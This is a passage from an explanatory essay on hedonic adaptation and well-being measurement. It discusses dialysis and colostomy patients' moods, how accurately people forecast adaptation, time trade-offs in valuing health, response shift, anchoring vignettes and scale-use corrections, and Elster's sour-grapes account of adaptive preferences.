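Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about one point, from 0.67 to −0.38, which would make an average moment unpleasant. Patients' measured mood was 0.13 points lower than healthy people's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error runs from about −0.06 to 0.32, so patients may have been somewhat less happy, but even 0.32 would be less than a third of the drop healthy people predicted.

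The patients also overestimated the effect of their illness. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 average of healthy people. Even after years with their condition, they had apparently not learned how little it affected their mood.

Patients recalled their week accurately, so there was no sign that they exaggerated how well they felt. Healthy people remembered their week as about 0.2 points worse than it had been. They may be too gloomy about other people's lives as well, but an error that small explains little of a one-point mistake.

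Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the unhappiest may have stayed away. But patients who declined and filled in a short questionnaire instead rated their typical mood 0.74, about the same as the participants did. Nobody had measured the patients' moods before their kidneys failed, so we can only infer adaptation from their similarity to the healthy group. That group had answered newspaper advertisements and may not have been typical either. Patients may also mean something different by "very pleasant" (response shift).

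Some patients might claim to be happier than they are when asked about their illness. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a telephone survey that tested this in people with Parkinson's disease. Half heard that the call came from the clinic that treated them, while the others thought university researchers were calling people in the area. Both groups reported the same average life satisfaction.

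### Three mistakes, and attempts to correct them

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why healthy people rate life with a disability lower than patients do. One is the focusing illusion, in which people think about what would change and forget what would stay the same. Someone who imagines being paralyzed pictures stairs and wheelchairs, and gives little thought to television, gossip or dinner with friends.

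If outsiders underestimated life with a disability mainly because they overlooked the rest of life (the focusing illusion), reminding them of it should raise their estimates. Physician Peter Ubel, behavioral economist George Loewenstein and their colleagues tried such reminders, but the reminders did not raise people's ratings of life with a disability. Riis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the focusing illusion does not explain the gap between outsiders' estimates and patients' reports.

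People may also imagine the wrong period of a disability. According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, someone who reads a description of blindness may respond to the thought of going blind rather than to being blind for a long time. The first weeks after losing one's sight are probably terrible, and a person who pictures them will rate all the years that follow as bad too.

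Asking healthy people to imagine a later period does not seem to be enough to correct their pessimism. In the dialysis study, 42 of the 49 healthy people were asked to imagine that they had already been on dialysis for at least a year, and they still predicted an average mood of −0.35. The other seven, who were not asked to do this, predicted a lower mood, but seven people are too few for a useful comparison.

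The most successful correction addressed people's failure to foresee their own adaptation. Ubel and colleagues asked people to recall good and bad events from their lives, and to consider whether their feelings had grown stronger or weaker and whether the long-term effect had been larger or smaller than they would have predicted. Afterward, people rated quality of life with paraplegia and with the loss of a leg below the knee higher.

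In an experiment on whose lives to save, an exercise in thinking about adaptation also raised the value that participants placed on saving people with paraplegia relative to healthy people. It brought their valuations of existing and newly acquired paraplegia to within 2% of each other. People who think about adaptation may therefore give less weight to the shock of becoming disabled, even when nobody tells them to ignore it.

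Outsiders sometimes rate life with a condition more highly than patients do. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in pain valued life with pain less highly than people without pain did. They had suspected that outsiders would underestimate how bad a condition is when nobody can see it. A wheelchair constantly reminds other people of a disability, whereas a colleague with severe back pain may look well.

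Patients and outsiders may also have different cases in mind when they rate the same disease. *It must be awful for them* (2006) raises the possibility that patients see more difference between mild and severe forms of a disease than outsiders do. If so, patients could rate life with mild emphysema higher than outsiders do and life with severe emphysema lower, and it would be too simple to call either group's ratings too high or too low.

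People who have just become disabled tend to be too optimistic about how much their well-being will improve. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, surveyed people about six weeks after an amputation and again about three months later. On average, they first rated their well-being 56 out of 100 and expected it to reach 63, but it was still 56 at the second survey. New colostomy patients expected to gain about ten points in their first month at home, but gained about four and later remembered gaining about nine.

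A healthy person who imagines an amputation compares two whole lives, one with the leg and one without. Someone who has just lost a leg is watching the wound heal and may expect everything else to improve at the same rate. She may also have largely adapted before the first survey.

### Years that patients would give up

Dialysis patients may be nearly as happy as healthy people and still be willing to give up years of life for a cure. Researchers measure this willingness with a time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients who imagined having 120 months to live would give up a median of 18 months for normal bowel function. In earlier research, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years.

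Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things that a mood score leaves out. A man on dialysis may be cheerful on most days and still mind that he can't take a long trip or eat what he likes. He may want those options even if he would seldom use them. On a desire theory of well-being, his illness harms him by frustrating these wants, even if he is cheerful. If he would give up a lot for a cure, a hedonist would have to say that he is offering too much.

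Patients overestimate how happy they would be in good health, which could also explain why they offer to give up so many years of life for it. Suppose the value of a year is its average mood, with a neutral mood counting as zero. Dialysis patients estimate their mood at 0.61 now and 1.16 in good health. Ten years at 0.61 add up to 6.1, the same as 5.3 years at 1.16, so a patient could rationally give up almost half of her remaining life. With the measured moods of 0.70 and 0.83, she should give up only about 1.6 years in ten. A mistaken forecast could therefore lead even people who cared only about mood to give up far too many years.

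Patients do seem to make this mistake about real cures. In *Mispredicting and misremembering*, Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008) surveyed people who received a kidney transplant. The recipients' quality of life improved less than they had predicted, but it did improve, so they still had good reason to want the transplant.

One experiment suggests that people want to avoid disability for reasons other than its effect on mood. In the experiment, which Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people valued paraplegia, colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain, and some of these people did the adaptation exercise first. If mistaken forecasts were the whole explanation, correcting them should have made people less willing to give up years of life. The exercise had no significant effect on how many years they would give up, or on the risk of death they would accept for a cure.

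The evidence is mixed. In *Sick but satisfied*, participants chose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. More of them chose the longer life when the person in poor health was described as highly satisfied with life or health. Perhaps a plain statement about satisfaction is more convincing than an exercise about one's own past. Or people may take "satisfied with life" to cover more than a pleasant mood, including the things that Loewenstein and Ubel think mood scores omit.

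Other research by Loewenstein and colleagues suggests that people don't simply add up pleasant moments, but give the end of a life weight out of proportion to its length. Participants imagined a patient who dies at 70 after a month in intensive care. Three-quarters would give up some healthy life to improve that last month in some way, such as less pain or more support for the family. The median sacrifice for a single improvement was more than seven months.

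### Former patients, and patients with reason to hope

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies*, surveyed 95 current colostomy patients, 100 former patients whose colostomies had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. The former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, so they seem well placed to compare the two. In a time trade-off, they valued life with a colostomy much less highly than the current patients did, and their answers were close to the public's.

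Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients ranked the colostomy low because they had forgotten what it was like and relied, as healthy people do, on a theory about how a colostomy affects life. The dialysis patients overestimated the happiness of good health, and people who have recovered from an illness might similarly underestimate how happy they were while ill. Alternatively, the former patients may have been right to rank the colostomy low, since they had lived both with and without one.

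A third possibility is that their colostomies really had been harder to live with. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed people who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation on the small intestine. At the start, 41 had a colostomy that surgeons could potentially reverse and 30 had a permanent one. The table shows their average ratings after they left the hospital.

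| | Reversible, one week | Reversible, six months | Permanent, one week | Permanent, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.44 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Present life, from worst to best possible (0 to 10) | 5.80 | 5.29 | 5.57 | 6.89 |

The people with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied, and those with a reversible one did not. This is surprising, because almost anyone would rather have a temporary disability than a permanent one. The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms, such as leaking bags, so daily discomfort probably doesn't explain the difference.

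Hope may get in the way of adaptation. Unlike someone whose colostomy is permanent, a woman who expects hers to be reversed in the spring has little reason to learn to live with it, reorganize her days or accept the loss. She may also keep comparing her present life with the one she expects to return to.

The evidence for this is thin. Only 33 people gave usable ratings at both one week and six months, and 14 of them had a reversible colostomy. Another 13 people with reversible colostomies had already had them reversed by six months, so their later ratings were not counted. Those still waiting may have been the people with complications or postponed operations, who had good reason to be dissatisfied. Smith and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the 33 people's later ratings with their own earlier ones, but this does not remove the problem, because the comparison still included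 only the 14 who were left waiting and not the 13 whose colostomies had been reversed.

Peeters and colleagues also recruited 107 colostomy patients at the University of Michigan, probably including many of the same people. They used a broader measure of well-being that included mood, and found no sign that permanent and reversible colostomies led to different results. Hope may slow adaptation, but these studies are a weak basis for advising doctors to discourage hope.

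If the effect is real, it is another reason to be careful with former patients' ratings. Their colostomies were all reversible, so they may never have adapted as well as current patients with permanent ones. Their memories could then be accurate but still be a poor guide to life with a permanent colostomy.

### Whose values should set the price of a cure

Health systems use ratings like these to decide which treatments to pay for. Loewenstein and Ubel describe how Britain makes decisions on new drugs partly by asking members of the public what they would give up to be rid of a condition. Economists turn the answers into a score between 0 and 1 and multiply it by years of life to compare treatments for different diseases.

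Suppose people with a condition would give up 2 of 10 years of life for a cure. They value 8 healthy years as much as 10 years with the condition, so the condition scores 0.8. Members of the public who imagine having it would give up 4 years, so their score is 0.6. The table shows how many years of full health each of two treatments gains for someone who would have 10 years to live.

| Treatment | Patients' score (0.8) | Public's score (0.6) |
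|---|---|---|
| Saves the person's life but leaves the condition | 8 | 6 |
| Cures the condition but does not lengthen life | 2 | 4 |

Using patients' scores makes saving the life worth more and curing the condition worth less. The two rows always add up to 10, so any change in the score that raises the value of one treatment lowers the value of the other. If each treatment costs $100,000, the cure costs $50,000 per healthy year on the patients' score and $25,000 on the public's. A health system that pays up to $30,000 per healthy year would then refuse the cure if it used the patients' score and fund it if it used the public's.

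The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the lower value given to disabled lives in health care priorities partly to the assumption that disability makes people badly off. Scoring life with a disability higher would correct this, but it would also weaken the case for treating disabled people's conditions.

Counting every year of life saved as a full year, while keeping the public's score for cures, would give different totals for the same outcome. Saving a person with the condition would count as 10 and curing her as 4, so doing both would count as 14. Saving someone who never had the condition would count as only 10, even though both people end up with ten healthy years.

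The main argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the condition is like. The public makes mistakes that researchers can partly correct, and it seems unfair for disabled people to suffer because of them. *Whom should we ask*, a review of arguments about whose values are more accurate, gives the example of someone with multiple sclerosis who has found that everyday frustrations bother her less than they used to, a change that a healthy person would be unlikely to think of.

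Critics of using patients' values argue that adaptation can hide a loss. *Adaptation and illness severity* lists denial among the ways people adapt, and some people, like Ben in the earlier example, come to expect less. If a high score comes from lowered expectations, a health system that relies on it will spend less on the people who have learned to ask for the least. The public also pays for the system through taxes or premiums, and anyone might need it, which is a reason to give the public a say even if patients are better informed.

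This objection is stronger against scores based on mood than against scores based on patients' own trade-offs. Colostomy patients have moods close to normal, so a cure would have almost no value on a mood-based score. But they would give up 18 months in 120 to live without a colostomy, which gives a score of 0.85, so a cure would still count as valuable. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that if mood were the only measure, a government could treat a rise in paraplegia as making little difference to welfare.

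They propose that the public should decide after learning how patients feel. A random sample of citizens would hear from experts, look at studies of patients' hour-to-hour moods, and discuss how much weight to give to other things like freedom and the ability to take part in social life.

Getting the information across is difficult. In an experiment by Ubel and colleagues, people chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first operation, the remaining 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication, such as a colostomy or long-lasting diarrhea. More than 90% of people said they would prefer each complication to death, yet most chose the operation with more deaths. Attempts to change their minds had little success.

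## Whether the answer scale has changed

A patient who called her health "fair" last year and calls it "good" today may feel better, or she may feel the same and now use "good" for what she once called "fair". In the second case, her use of the word has changed but she has not adapted. Such changes in word use could account for some of the partial recovery after disability in the panel studies and some of the fading pleasure of families in new houses.

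*Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a person with chronic pain who usually rated it 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. After the much worse pain of a kidney stone, the person rated the same chronic pain 5. Anyone who took the ratings at face value would wrongly conclude that the chronic pain had eased by two points.

### Three changes under one name

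*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) divides response shift into the standard three parts. In recalibration, people change the standard they use to choose an answer, as the kidney stone patient did. In reprioritization, they change how much weight they give different parts of life. In reconceptualization, they change their idea of what the question is about.

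It can be hard to tell whether someone is better off or is only interpreting the question differently. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, retells the case of a man in chemotherapy who was asked whether he was limited in his hobbies. He answered "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could not garden at all, but he had taken up reading, and he answered "a little". He may have come to enjoy reading as much as gardening, or he may have stopped counting gardening as his hobby.

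Only recalibration is a measurement error. If a woman feels the same about her life but her answer rises from 5 to 7, the two extra points are false. If her answer rises because she now cares more about her grandchildren and less about the job she had to give up, her 7 may be a correct report of how satisfied she is. Whether the change in priorities is good for her is a separate question about wants. Similarly, if a man has begun to count his faith as part of his quality of life, his answer is accurate for the question as he now understands it.

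Peter Ubel, Yvette Peeters and Dylan Smith objected in 2010 to using one label for all three. As Fabian quotes them, the literature "lumps together sources of measurement error" with causes of real change in quality of life. A health service that learns that half of a patient group's improvement was response shift therefore cannot tell whether to subtract that half as measurement error or count it as real improvement.

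Defenders of the wider term answer that new priorities also make scores hard to compare. If a patient's 5 was mostly about her health and her later 7 is mostly about her family, the two-point difference doesn't measure a change in either. This is a good reason to be wary of subtracting one score from the other, but not a reason to distrust the 7. The two sides differ little, and *Why should changing the bathwater have to harm the baby?* (Ubel and Smith, 2010) lists several points of agreement, including that the term describes its subject poorly.

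A change in the standard people use to judge their lives can also change how they feel. Fabian's example is someone in a pandemic lockdown who stops dwelling on the closed gym and thinks about how lucky she is not to be ill. She now judges her life by a lower standard, and she feels better because of it. Adjusting her answer to cancel out the change in standard would also remove a real improvement in how she feels.

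Response shift is common in studies of patients but usually modest. Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies, 130 of which detected at least one response shift, but only 16% of the 4,868 effects that researchers had tested showed one. Most of the median effects for recalibration were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and those for the other two parts rarely exceeded 0.15. A recalibration of 0.25 standard deviations would be more than half of the smallest fall in satisfaction that Lucas found after disability, and a fifth of the largest.

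Ratings alone cannot show whether the scale or the feeling has changed. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, write the two possibilities as equations, which in words are roughly these:

hedonic treadmill: answer = report of (feeling, which depends on circumstances and aspirations)

changed scale: answer = report of (feeling, which depends on circumstances), graded by aspirations

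In both cases, rising aspirations offset better circumstances, so the answer stays at 7. A person on the hedonic treadmill feels no better, whereas one whose scale has changed feels better but rates her life more strictly. Researchers need more information to tell which has happened, and they have tried several kinds.

### Rating the same described person

With anchoring vignettes, researchers compare how different respondents rate the same imaginary people. Suppose Dewi and Hasan both rate their own mobility "good" on a scale of very bad, bad, fair, good and very good. An interviewer then describes two imaginary people. Person A can walk 200 meters without help, but gets chest pains and runs out of breath. Person B can walk several kilometers but finds hills hard.

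| | Own mobility | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewi | Good | Good | Very good |
| Hasan | Good | Bad | Fair |

Dewi places herself level with A and below B, and Hasan places himself above both. If we trust the comparison, Hasan gets around much better than Dewi, although they would look equal in a survey with only the first column.

The correction works only if everyone pictures the same person when they hear the description, and rates that person on the scale they use for themselves. If Dewi is 75 and imagines A as a woman of her own age, while Hasan is 30 and imagines a man of 30, they have rated two different people. Or suppose Dewi judges strangers more kindly than herself, and A would be "bad" by the standard she uses for her own mobility. She is then better off than A, and the correction has wrongly moved her down.

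The economist Angus Deaton and others have raised objections of this kind. According to the summary in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), respondents may differ in their empathy for the imaginary person, or may fill in missing details from their own lives. An experiment by Ubel and colleagues, which Fabian describes, suggests that the second worry is realistic. People asked to rate their health against "perfect health", with no age given, had in mind something between the perfect health of a 20-year-old and that of someone their own age. An 80-year-old and a 40-year-old were therefore using different scales, and a vignette that leaves out the person's age can lead to the same difference.

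Bago d'Uva, van Doorslaer and colleagues (2008), in *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?*, applied the method to about 20,000 adults in Indonesia, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and three Chinese provinces. People reported how much difficulty they had with six areas of health, such as moving around, pain and memory, and some also rated vignettes. Person A comes from this survey. In Indonesia, 7% of respondents thought A had no mobility problem, 19% a mild one, 35% a moderate one, 36% a severe one and 3% an extreme one.

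Bago d'Uva and colleagues assumed that each person's health lies on a continuous line, which the person divides into five answers. They used the vignette ratings to find where different groups place the divisions. The groups placed them differently, but correcting for this changed the measured health gaps very little. Gaps between people with more and less education became slightly smaller in Indonesia and India, and gaps between richer and poorer people tended to become larger.

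The correction for income fits Sen's worry, because it implies that poorer people were more lenient about the same problem. The correction for education goes against it. If people without schooling had learned to put up with illness, adjusting for their standards should have widened the gap. The Indian sample came from a single state, so it cannot show whether people in Kerala and Bihar use different scales.

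Corrections between countries have been larger. In *Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way?*, which covers older people in ten European countries, differences in scale use explained much of the raw difference in life satisfaction. Fabian reports that Denmark fell from first place to fifth after the correction. Bago d'Uva and colleagues cite a study by Arie Kapteyn and colleagues in which about half of the difference in self-reported work disability between the Netherlands and the United States came from how people reported it. Neighbors share a language and a health system, so they probably use words like "moderate" more alike than people in two countries do. But people in different countries may also picture different people when they hear the same description, which would make the corrections too large or too small.

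### Questions with the same right answer for everyone

Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid the problems with asking about imaginary people by also asking about things that respondents could see, such as how dark a circle was on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone saw the same circle, so if one person rated it 60 and another 75, they must have perceived it differently or used the scale differently. They put 18 calibration questions, including some vignettes, to 3,358 people recruited online.

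People who gave high numbers to circles and vignettes also tended to give high numbers to their own well-being. Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's habits with two figures:

person's answer = shifter + stretcher × average person's answer + error

Someone with a shifter of 10 and a stretcher of 0.8 would answer 66 where the average person answers 70, and 34 where the average person answers 30. She uses less of the scale, so her answers make good years look worse and bad years look better than the average person's would.

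Adjusting for these habits barely changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it did change several of the results for anxiety. The largest effect was on inequality. After Benjamin and colleagues removed differences in scale use and random error, the variance in well-being between people fell by more than half. As a check, they asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in ordinary units. The adjusted ratings matched the real heights better than the raw ratings.

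The method works only if people use the answer scale the same way when they rate circles as when they rate their lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is general across topics and the rest is specific to particular topics. The specific part probably matters more for illness and disability. Months in intensive care might change what a patient means by "severe pain" without changing how she rates the darkness of a circle.

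Panel studies compare people with themselves, which cancels out a constant habit of answering too high. This doesn't correct for differences in how much of the scale people use, or for changes in how a person uses it. When Benjamin and colleagues questioned some people again, typically seven weeks later, only about half of the variation in the shifter (how high or low a person tends to answer) had persisted, compared with nearly 90% for the stretcher (how much of the scale they use).

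### Asking people to rate their past again

Another approach, which medical researchers call the then-test, is to ask people today how they were doing at the time of an earlier survey and compare their answer with the one they gave then. If they remember their feelings correctly and rate both past and present on today's scale, any difference between the two answers shows how far the scale has moved. In the earlier example, this question would distinguish Ana from Ben.

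Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, used the method with 44 Dutch patients who had recently injured their spinal cords. Patients marked their health on a line from death (0) to perfect health (1) and also did a time trade-off. The table shows their average scores shortly before they left the rehabilitation center and several months after they went home, and how they then remembered the earlier time.

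| | Before discharge | At home | Before discharge, as recalled at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the line | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Time trade-off | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The patients' marks on the line showed no progress, but they remembered having been worse before. Their time trade-off scores improved somewhat, and they remembered their earlier scores almost exactly. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout infer that the patients had come to interpret the line differently, because "halfway to perfect health" has no fixed meaning, whereas a year is the same length however one feels. The patients seem to have become stricter in rating their health, perhaps because they discovered at home what they still could not do.

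With 44 people, the gain in the time trade-off between the two interviews could be due to chance. Still, the result may help explain why newly disabled patients seemed overoptimistic. If they rated themselves more strictly in the second survey than in the first, some may have improved as much as they had expected.

The main weakness of all such comparisons is that they rely on memory. In an experiment by Michael Ross, students took a course that was supposed to improve their study skills but did not. According to Fabian, students who rated their skills 6 out of 10 both before and after the course remembered starting at 4. They assumed the course must have helped and inferred that they had started lower.

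Prati and Senik (2020), in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, studied more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France. On average, participants remembered being less happy than they had said at the time, and so overstated their improvement.

In their 2026 paper, Prati and Senik tried to measure this bias and subtract it. About 1,650 Americans rated their lives, and two weeks later rated from memory how their lives had been at the first interview. The ratings from memory were 0.12 points lower than the original ones on a scale of 0 to 10. Since few people change their scale in two weeks, Prati and Senik treated the 0.12 as pure memory error and assumed that this error stays the same over longer periods.

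They then applied the correction to American polls from 1959 to 2008, which had asked people to rate their lives now and five years ago. In 1959 the average rating was 6.58. In 1964, people rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92 on average. Subtracting 0.12 from the 0.66 difference to correct for memory gives an estimate of 0.54 for how much stricter the scale had become. If the whole scale had shifted up by that amount, the 1964 average of 6.81 would have been 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

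When this step is repeated over half a century, the corrected figure doubles if the whole scale moved up, and grows about two and a half times if only its upper end stretched. The ratings people gave at the time show no clear trend within any one series of polls. Prati and Senik do not believe that American happiness doubled. They expect the truth to lie between the corrected figure, which assumes that people never adapted, and the raw ratings, which assume that the scale never changed.

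This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that memory error is constant. Prati and Senik tested the assumption by asking 557 British people to recall their income bracket, and found that the average error was the same after one year as after two. But income is a matter of record, so people have less room to adjust their memory of it to fit a story about how their lives have improved. On average, Americans rated their lives 0.74 points higher than they remembered them being five years earlier, and a memory error of that size would account for the whole rise.

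The correction can also lower the result. Average life ratings in Ukraine were the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But in 2023 people remembered 2018 as much better than they had rated it at the time, and the corrected average fell by almost two points. The stable rating may well have concealed serious harm, because war can make people imagine a much worse life as the bottom of the scale and so give a worse life the same rating as before. But Ukrainians may also have remembered the years before the invasion as happier than they were.

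Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, found a similar pattern among individuals in Britain. Events that lower satisfaction, especially unemployment and widowhood, tend to make people give a higher rating to the same level of satisfaction. Some of the recovery of widows and widowers in the German panel may therefore be a change of scale. The finding also suggests that unemployment is even worse than the ratings show, because unemployed people's ratings hardly recover despite this more lenient scoring.

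Having a child may make people happier even though their ratings fall. In German data from the 1980s, the raw ratings fell by 0.15 points in the year of a birth, but Prati and Senik's correction turned this into a gain of 0.05 or 0.20, depending on how they assumed the scale had changed. New parents may be happier but have a higher standard for a happy life, or they may remember their childless years as emptier than they seemed at the time.

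A simpler question asks only whether life is better or worse than a year ago, which people can answer without a numerical scale. Fabian reports that in a British panel, the answers had a correlation of just 0.22 with the life satisfaction ratings. A changed scale would produce such a low figure, but so would poor memory, or people answering quickly and picking a slightly different number each time.

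### Moods and later behavior

When people are asked how they feel at the moment, they don't have to remember or sum up a whole life, but they still have to use a scale. We have to assume that illness did not change what the dialysis patients meant by "very pleasant" if we take their good moods at face value. Benjamin and colleagues' adjustment also mattered more for anxiety than for life satisfaction, so questions about feelings are not automatically safer.

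Later outcomes such as death provide a check that doesn't depend on how people use the answer scale. If poor people rated their health one step too high, those who answered "good" would die at a higher rate than rich people who gave the same answer. Bago d'Uva and colleagues cite a Swedish study that tested this and found that self-rated health predicted death equally well at all social levels. They also cite Aboriginal Australians, who tend to report better health than the general population even though their death rates are much higher. The check works only if the same state of health carries the same risk of death in both groups. A treatable illness kills more people where there is no clinic, so differences in medical care, rather than in how people use the scale, can explain part of a gap in death rates.

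Prati and Senik used behavior to test their correction. They followed Germans in the 1980s and asked whether a change in well-being predicted marriage, a birth or the end of unemployment a year later. The corrected figures predicted marriages and births better than the raw ratings did, and predicted the end of unemployment about as well. Neither measure predicted whether a landlord would end the person's lease, which is reassuring because a tenant's happiness should not affect that decision.

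The test shows that people's memories of last year contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence that those memories are accurate. For example, a man who has fallen in love may wrongly remember the previous year as miserable and still be more likely than most to marry.

### How far the problem undermines satisfaction data

Fabian thinks changes of scale, which he calls scale norming, make life satisfaction unsuitable for some of its most ambitious uses. To pick a number, people have to decide which parts of their lives to consider, how to weigh them, and what range of lives the scale should cover. A man might think mainly about his business in June and his family in December. Someone who has answered 8 may keep answering 8 as her life improves, to leave room at the top. Fabian suggests this could be why national averages seldom rise above 8.

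Such changes would matter most when governments use satisfaction points to choose between policies. Suppose two programs each raise people's satisfaction by one point, but the second also shows participants what a better life looks like, so they rate their own lives half a point more strictly. A survey would show a gain of 1 point for the first program and 0.5 for the second. A government choosing by survey scores would then prefer the first, though both do the same good.

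Many researchers have replied that the apparent changes of scale are errors of memory, and Fabian designed a survey to answer them. He asked 278 master's students and 1,050 other Australians to draw a line showing their satisfaction over the past ten years. They also rated their current satisfaction and reported the rating they would have given ten years ago. A bad memory should distort the drawing and the ratings alike, so he looked for people whose drawings did not match their ratings.

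Fabian counted 180 people, or 13.6%, whose drawn line did not match their numbers. In 82 cases the line rose or fell substantially but the numbers changed little or not at all. In the other 98, the line and the numbers moved in opposite directions. This second group is weaker evidence of a changed scale, because Fabian set no minimum size for the disagreement. Someone who drew a slight rise and then gave a number one point lower would count, and ordinary carelessness could produce that. Fabian accepts that the survey cannot prove that anyone's scale had changed, since he did not ask people what their numbers meant.

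Interviews can fill that gap. In *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) questioned people at length about how they arrived at their answers. They found reasons to doubt the usual assumptions, such as the idea that each step on the scale is the same size.

The newest large test of whether people treat the steps on the scale as equal is more encouraging. In the experiments reported in *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025), people departed only mildly from equal steps. The researchers then recalculated more than 30,000 results from over 80 economics papers to see how much such departures would matter. The departures almost never changed whether something raised or lowered well-being, but they often changed how much it mattered compared with something else. So we can rely on the finding that unemployment makes people less satisfied,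 but not on a claim that it is three times as bad as divorce. The test covers only the spacing of the steps. Even when the steps are equal, the same score can stand for a different level of satisfaction from one year to the next.

People think their own scales move. Prati and Senik asked 1,627 Americans whether their idea of the best possible life, the top of the scale, had changed over five years. 42% said it had risen, 20% said it had fallen and 38% said it had stayed the same. For the worst possible life, half reported no change, 32% said it was now worse and 18% said it was better. Only 30% thought neither end had moved. People will tend to understate their progress if the top of their scale has risen, and their losses if the bottom has dropped.

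## Wants that shrink to fit what is available

The fox in Aesop's fable jumps for a bunch of grapes, misses, and decides they were probably sour. He is still hungry, and he means the same thing by "sour" as he always did, but he no longer wants the grapes. Elster based his account of adaptive preferences on this fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He asked, in effect, whether the fox loses anything when someone fences off the vine, if we judge how people are doing by whether they have what they want.

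### How the grapes turn sour

On Elster's account, wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable, and the discomfort goes away if the want does. The fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to, and without noticing that he changed his mind because he couldn't reach them. If he did notice, the change would hardly comfort him. Psychologists explain similar behavior with cognitive dissonance theory, according to which people feel uneasy when their thoughts and actions conflict, and adjust one to fit the other.

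A person can lack a want, or seem to, for other reasons. Suppose a brick kiln worker says she doesn't care about promotion. She may have tried the supervisor's job for a month and hated it. She may have taught herself over a year to stop minding, as a Stoic might. Elster calls this character planning, and it differs from the fox's case because she chose the change and knows it. She may never have heard of a woman supervisor, so it never occurred to her to want the job. Or she may want it badly and keep quiet because the owner dislikes complaints.

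She would give an interviewer the same answer in every case, but she would probably behave differently if the owner opened promotion to women.

| Why she says she doesn't want promotion | What she would probably do if women could be promoted |
|---|---|
| Sour grapes | Start wanting it again |
| She tried the job and disliked it | Turn it down |
| She trained herself not to want it | Turn it down, unless she gives up her resolution |
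| She never knew women could have it | Form a new want, perhaps after seeing another woman do it |
| She wants it but won't say so | Apply at once |

Elster used a similar test to separate adaptation from learning. Suppose a man moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer city life. If he moves back and soon prefers the country again, his wants are changing with his circumstances. If he had learned what both places are like, he should still prefer the city after moving back.

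Sen and Nussbaum mostly have in mind people who never knew an alternative, unlike the fox, who had seen the grapes. Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker in Nussbaum's book, supported the children on her own wages and did all the housework while her husband spent his earnings on himself. This didn't seem wrong to her, and Nussbaum mentions no earlier time when she had hoped for something else. Nussbaum opens the chapter with a Rabindranath Tagore story in which a wife writes to her husband that she rarely saw any deprivation in the way he kept the women of the house.

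False beliefs can also keep people from wanting something. Sen describes societies that reserve certain skilled jobs for men, where people may come to believe that women lack the skills.

Psychologists can easily give people a goal and then put it out of reach, but they can't raise someone in ignorance of it, so their experiments are better evidence about cases like the fox's than about cases like Jayamma's.

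### A bad score followed by a good one

Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested the fable in six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States, reported in *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020). In most of the experiments, people took a practice version of a cognitive test and received a made-up result. As Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* describes, half heard that they had scored in the bottom 20% and half in the top 20%. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would be if they reached the top 10% on the real test.

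People who thought they had failed the practice test predicted less happiness from a top score on the real test. They also said the test had little to do with who they were or with their future success. Then everyone received a top score on the real test, and the two groups were equally happy. Those who had "failed" were much happier than they had predicted.

If they had stopped caring about the test, a high score should not have pleased them so much. Either the want came back as soon as the score was within reach, as Elster predicts, or it never went away. They may have played down the test to save face in front of the researchers, who suspect that people knew deep down that it mattered. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

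The whole process also took place within one experiment, whereas a young man who fails a university entrance exam and gives up on the idea has decades to find other things to want. If he were offered a place at 50, it might no longer appeal to him. Giving up need not involve self-deception. Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* reports on a review of 235 studies, which concluded that adjusting one's goals in response to difficulty is often better than persisting.

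### Outcomes that people are stuck with

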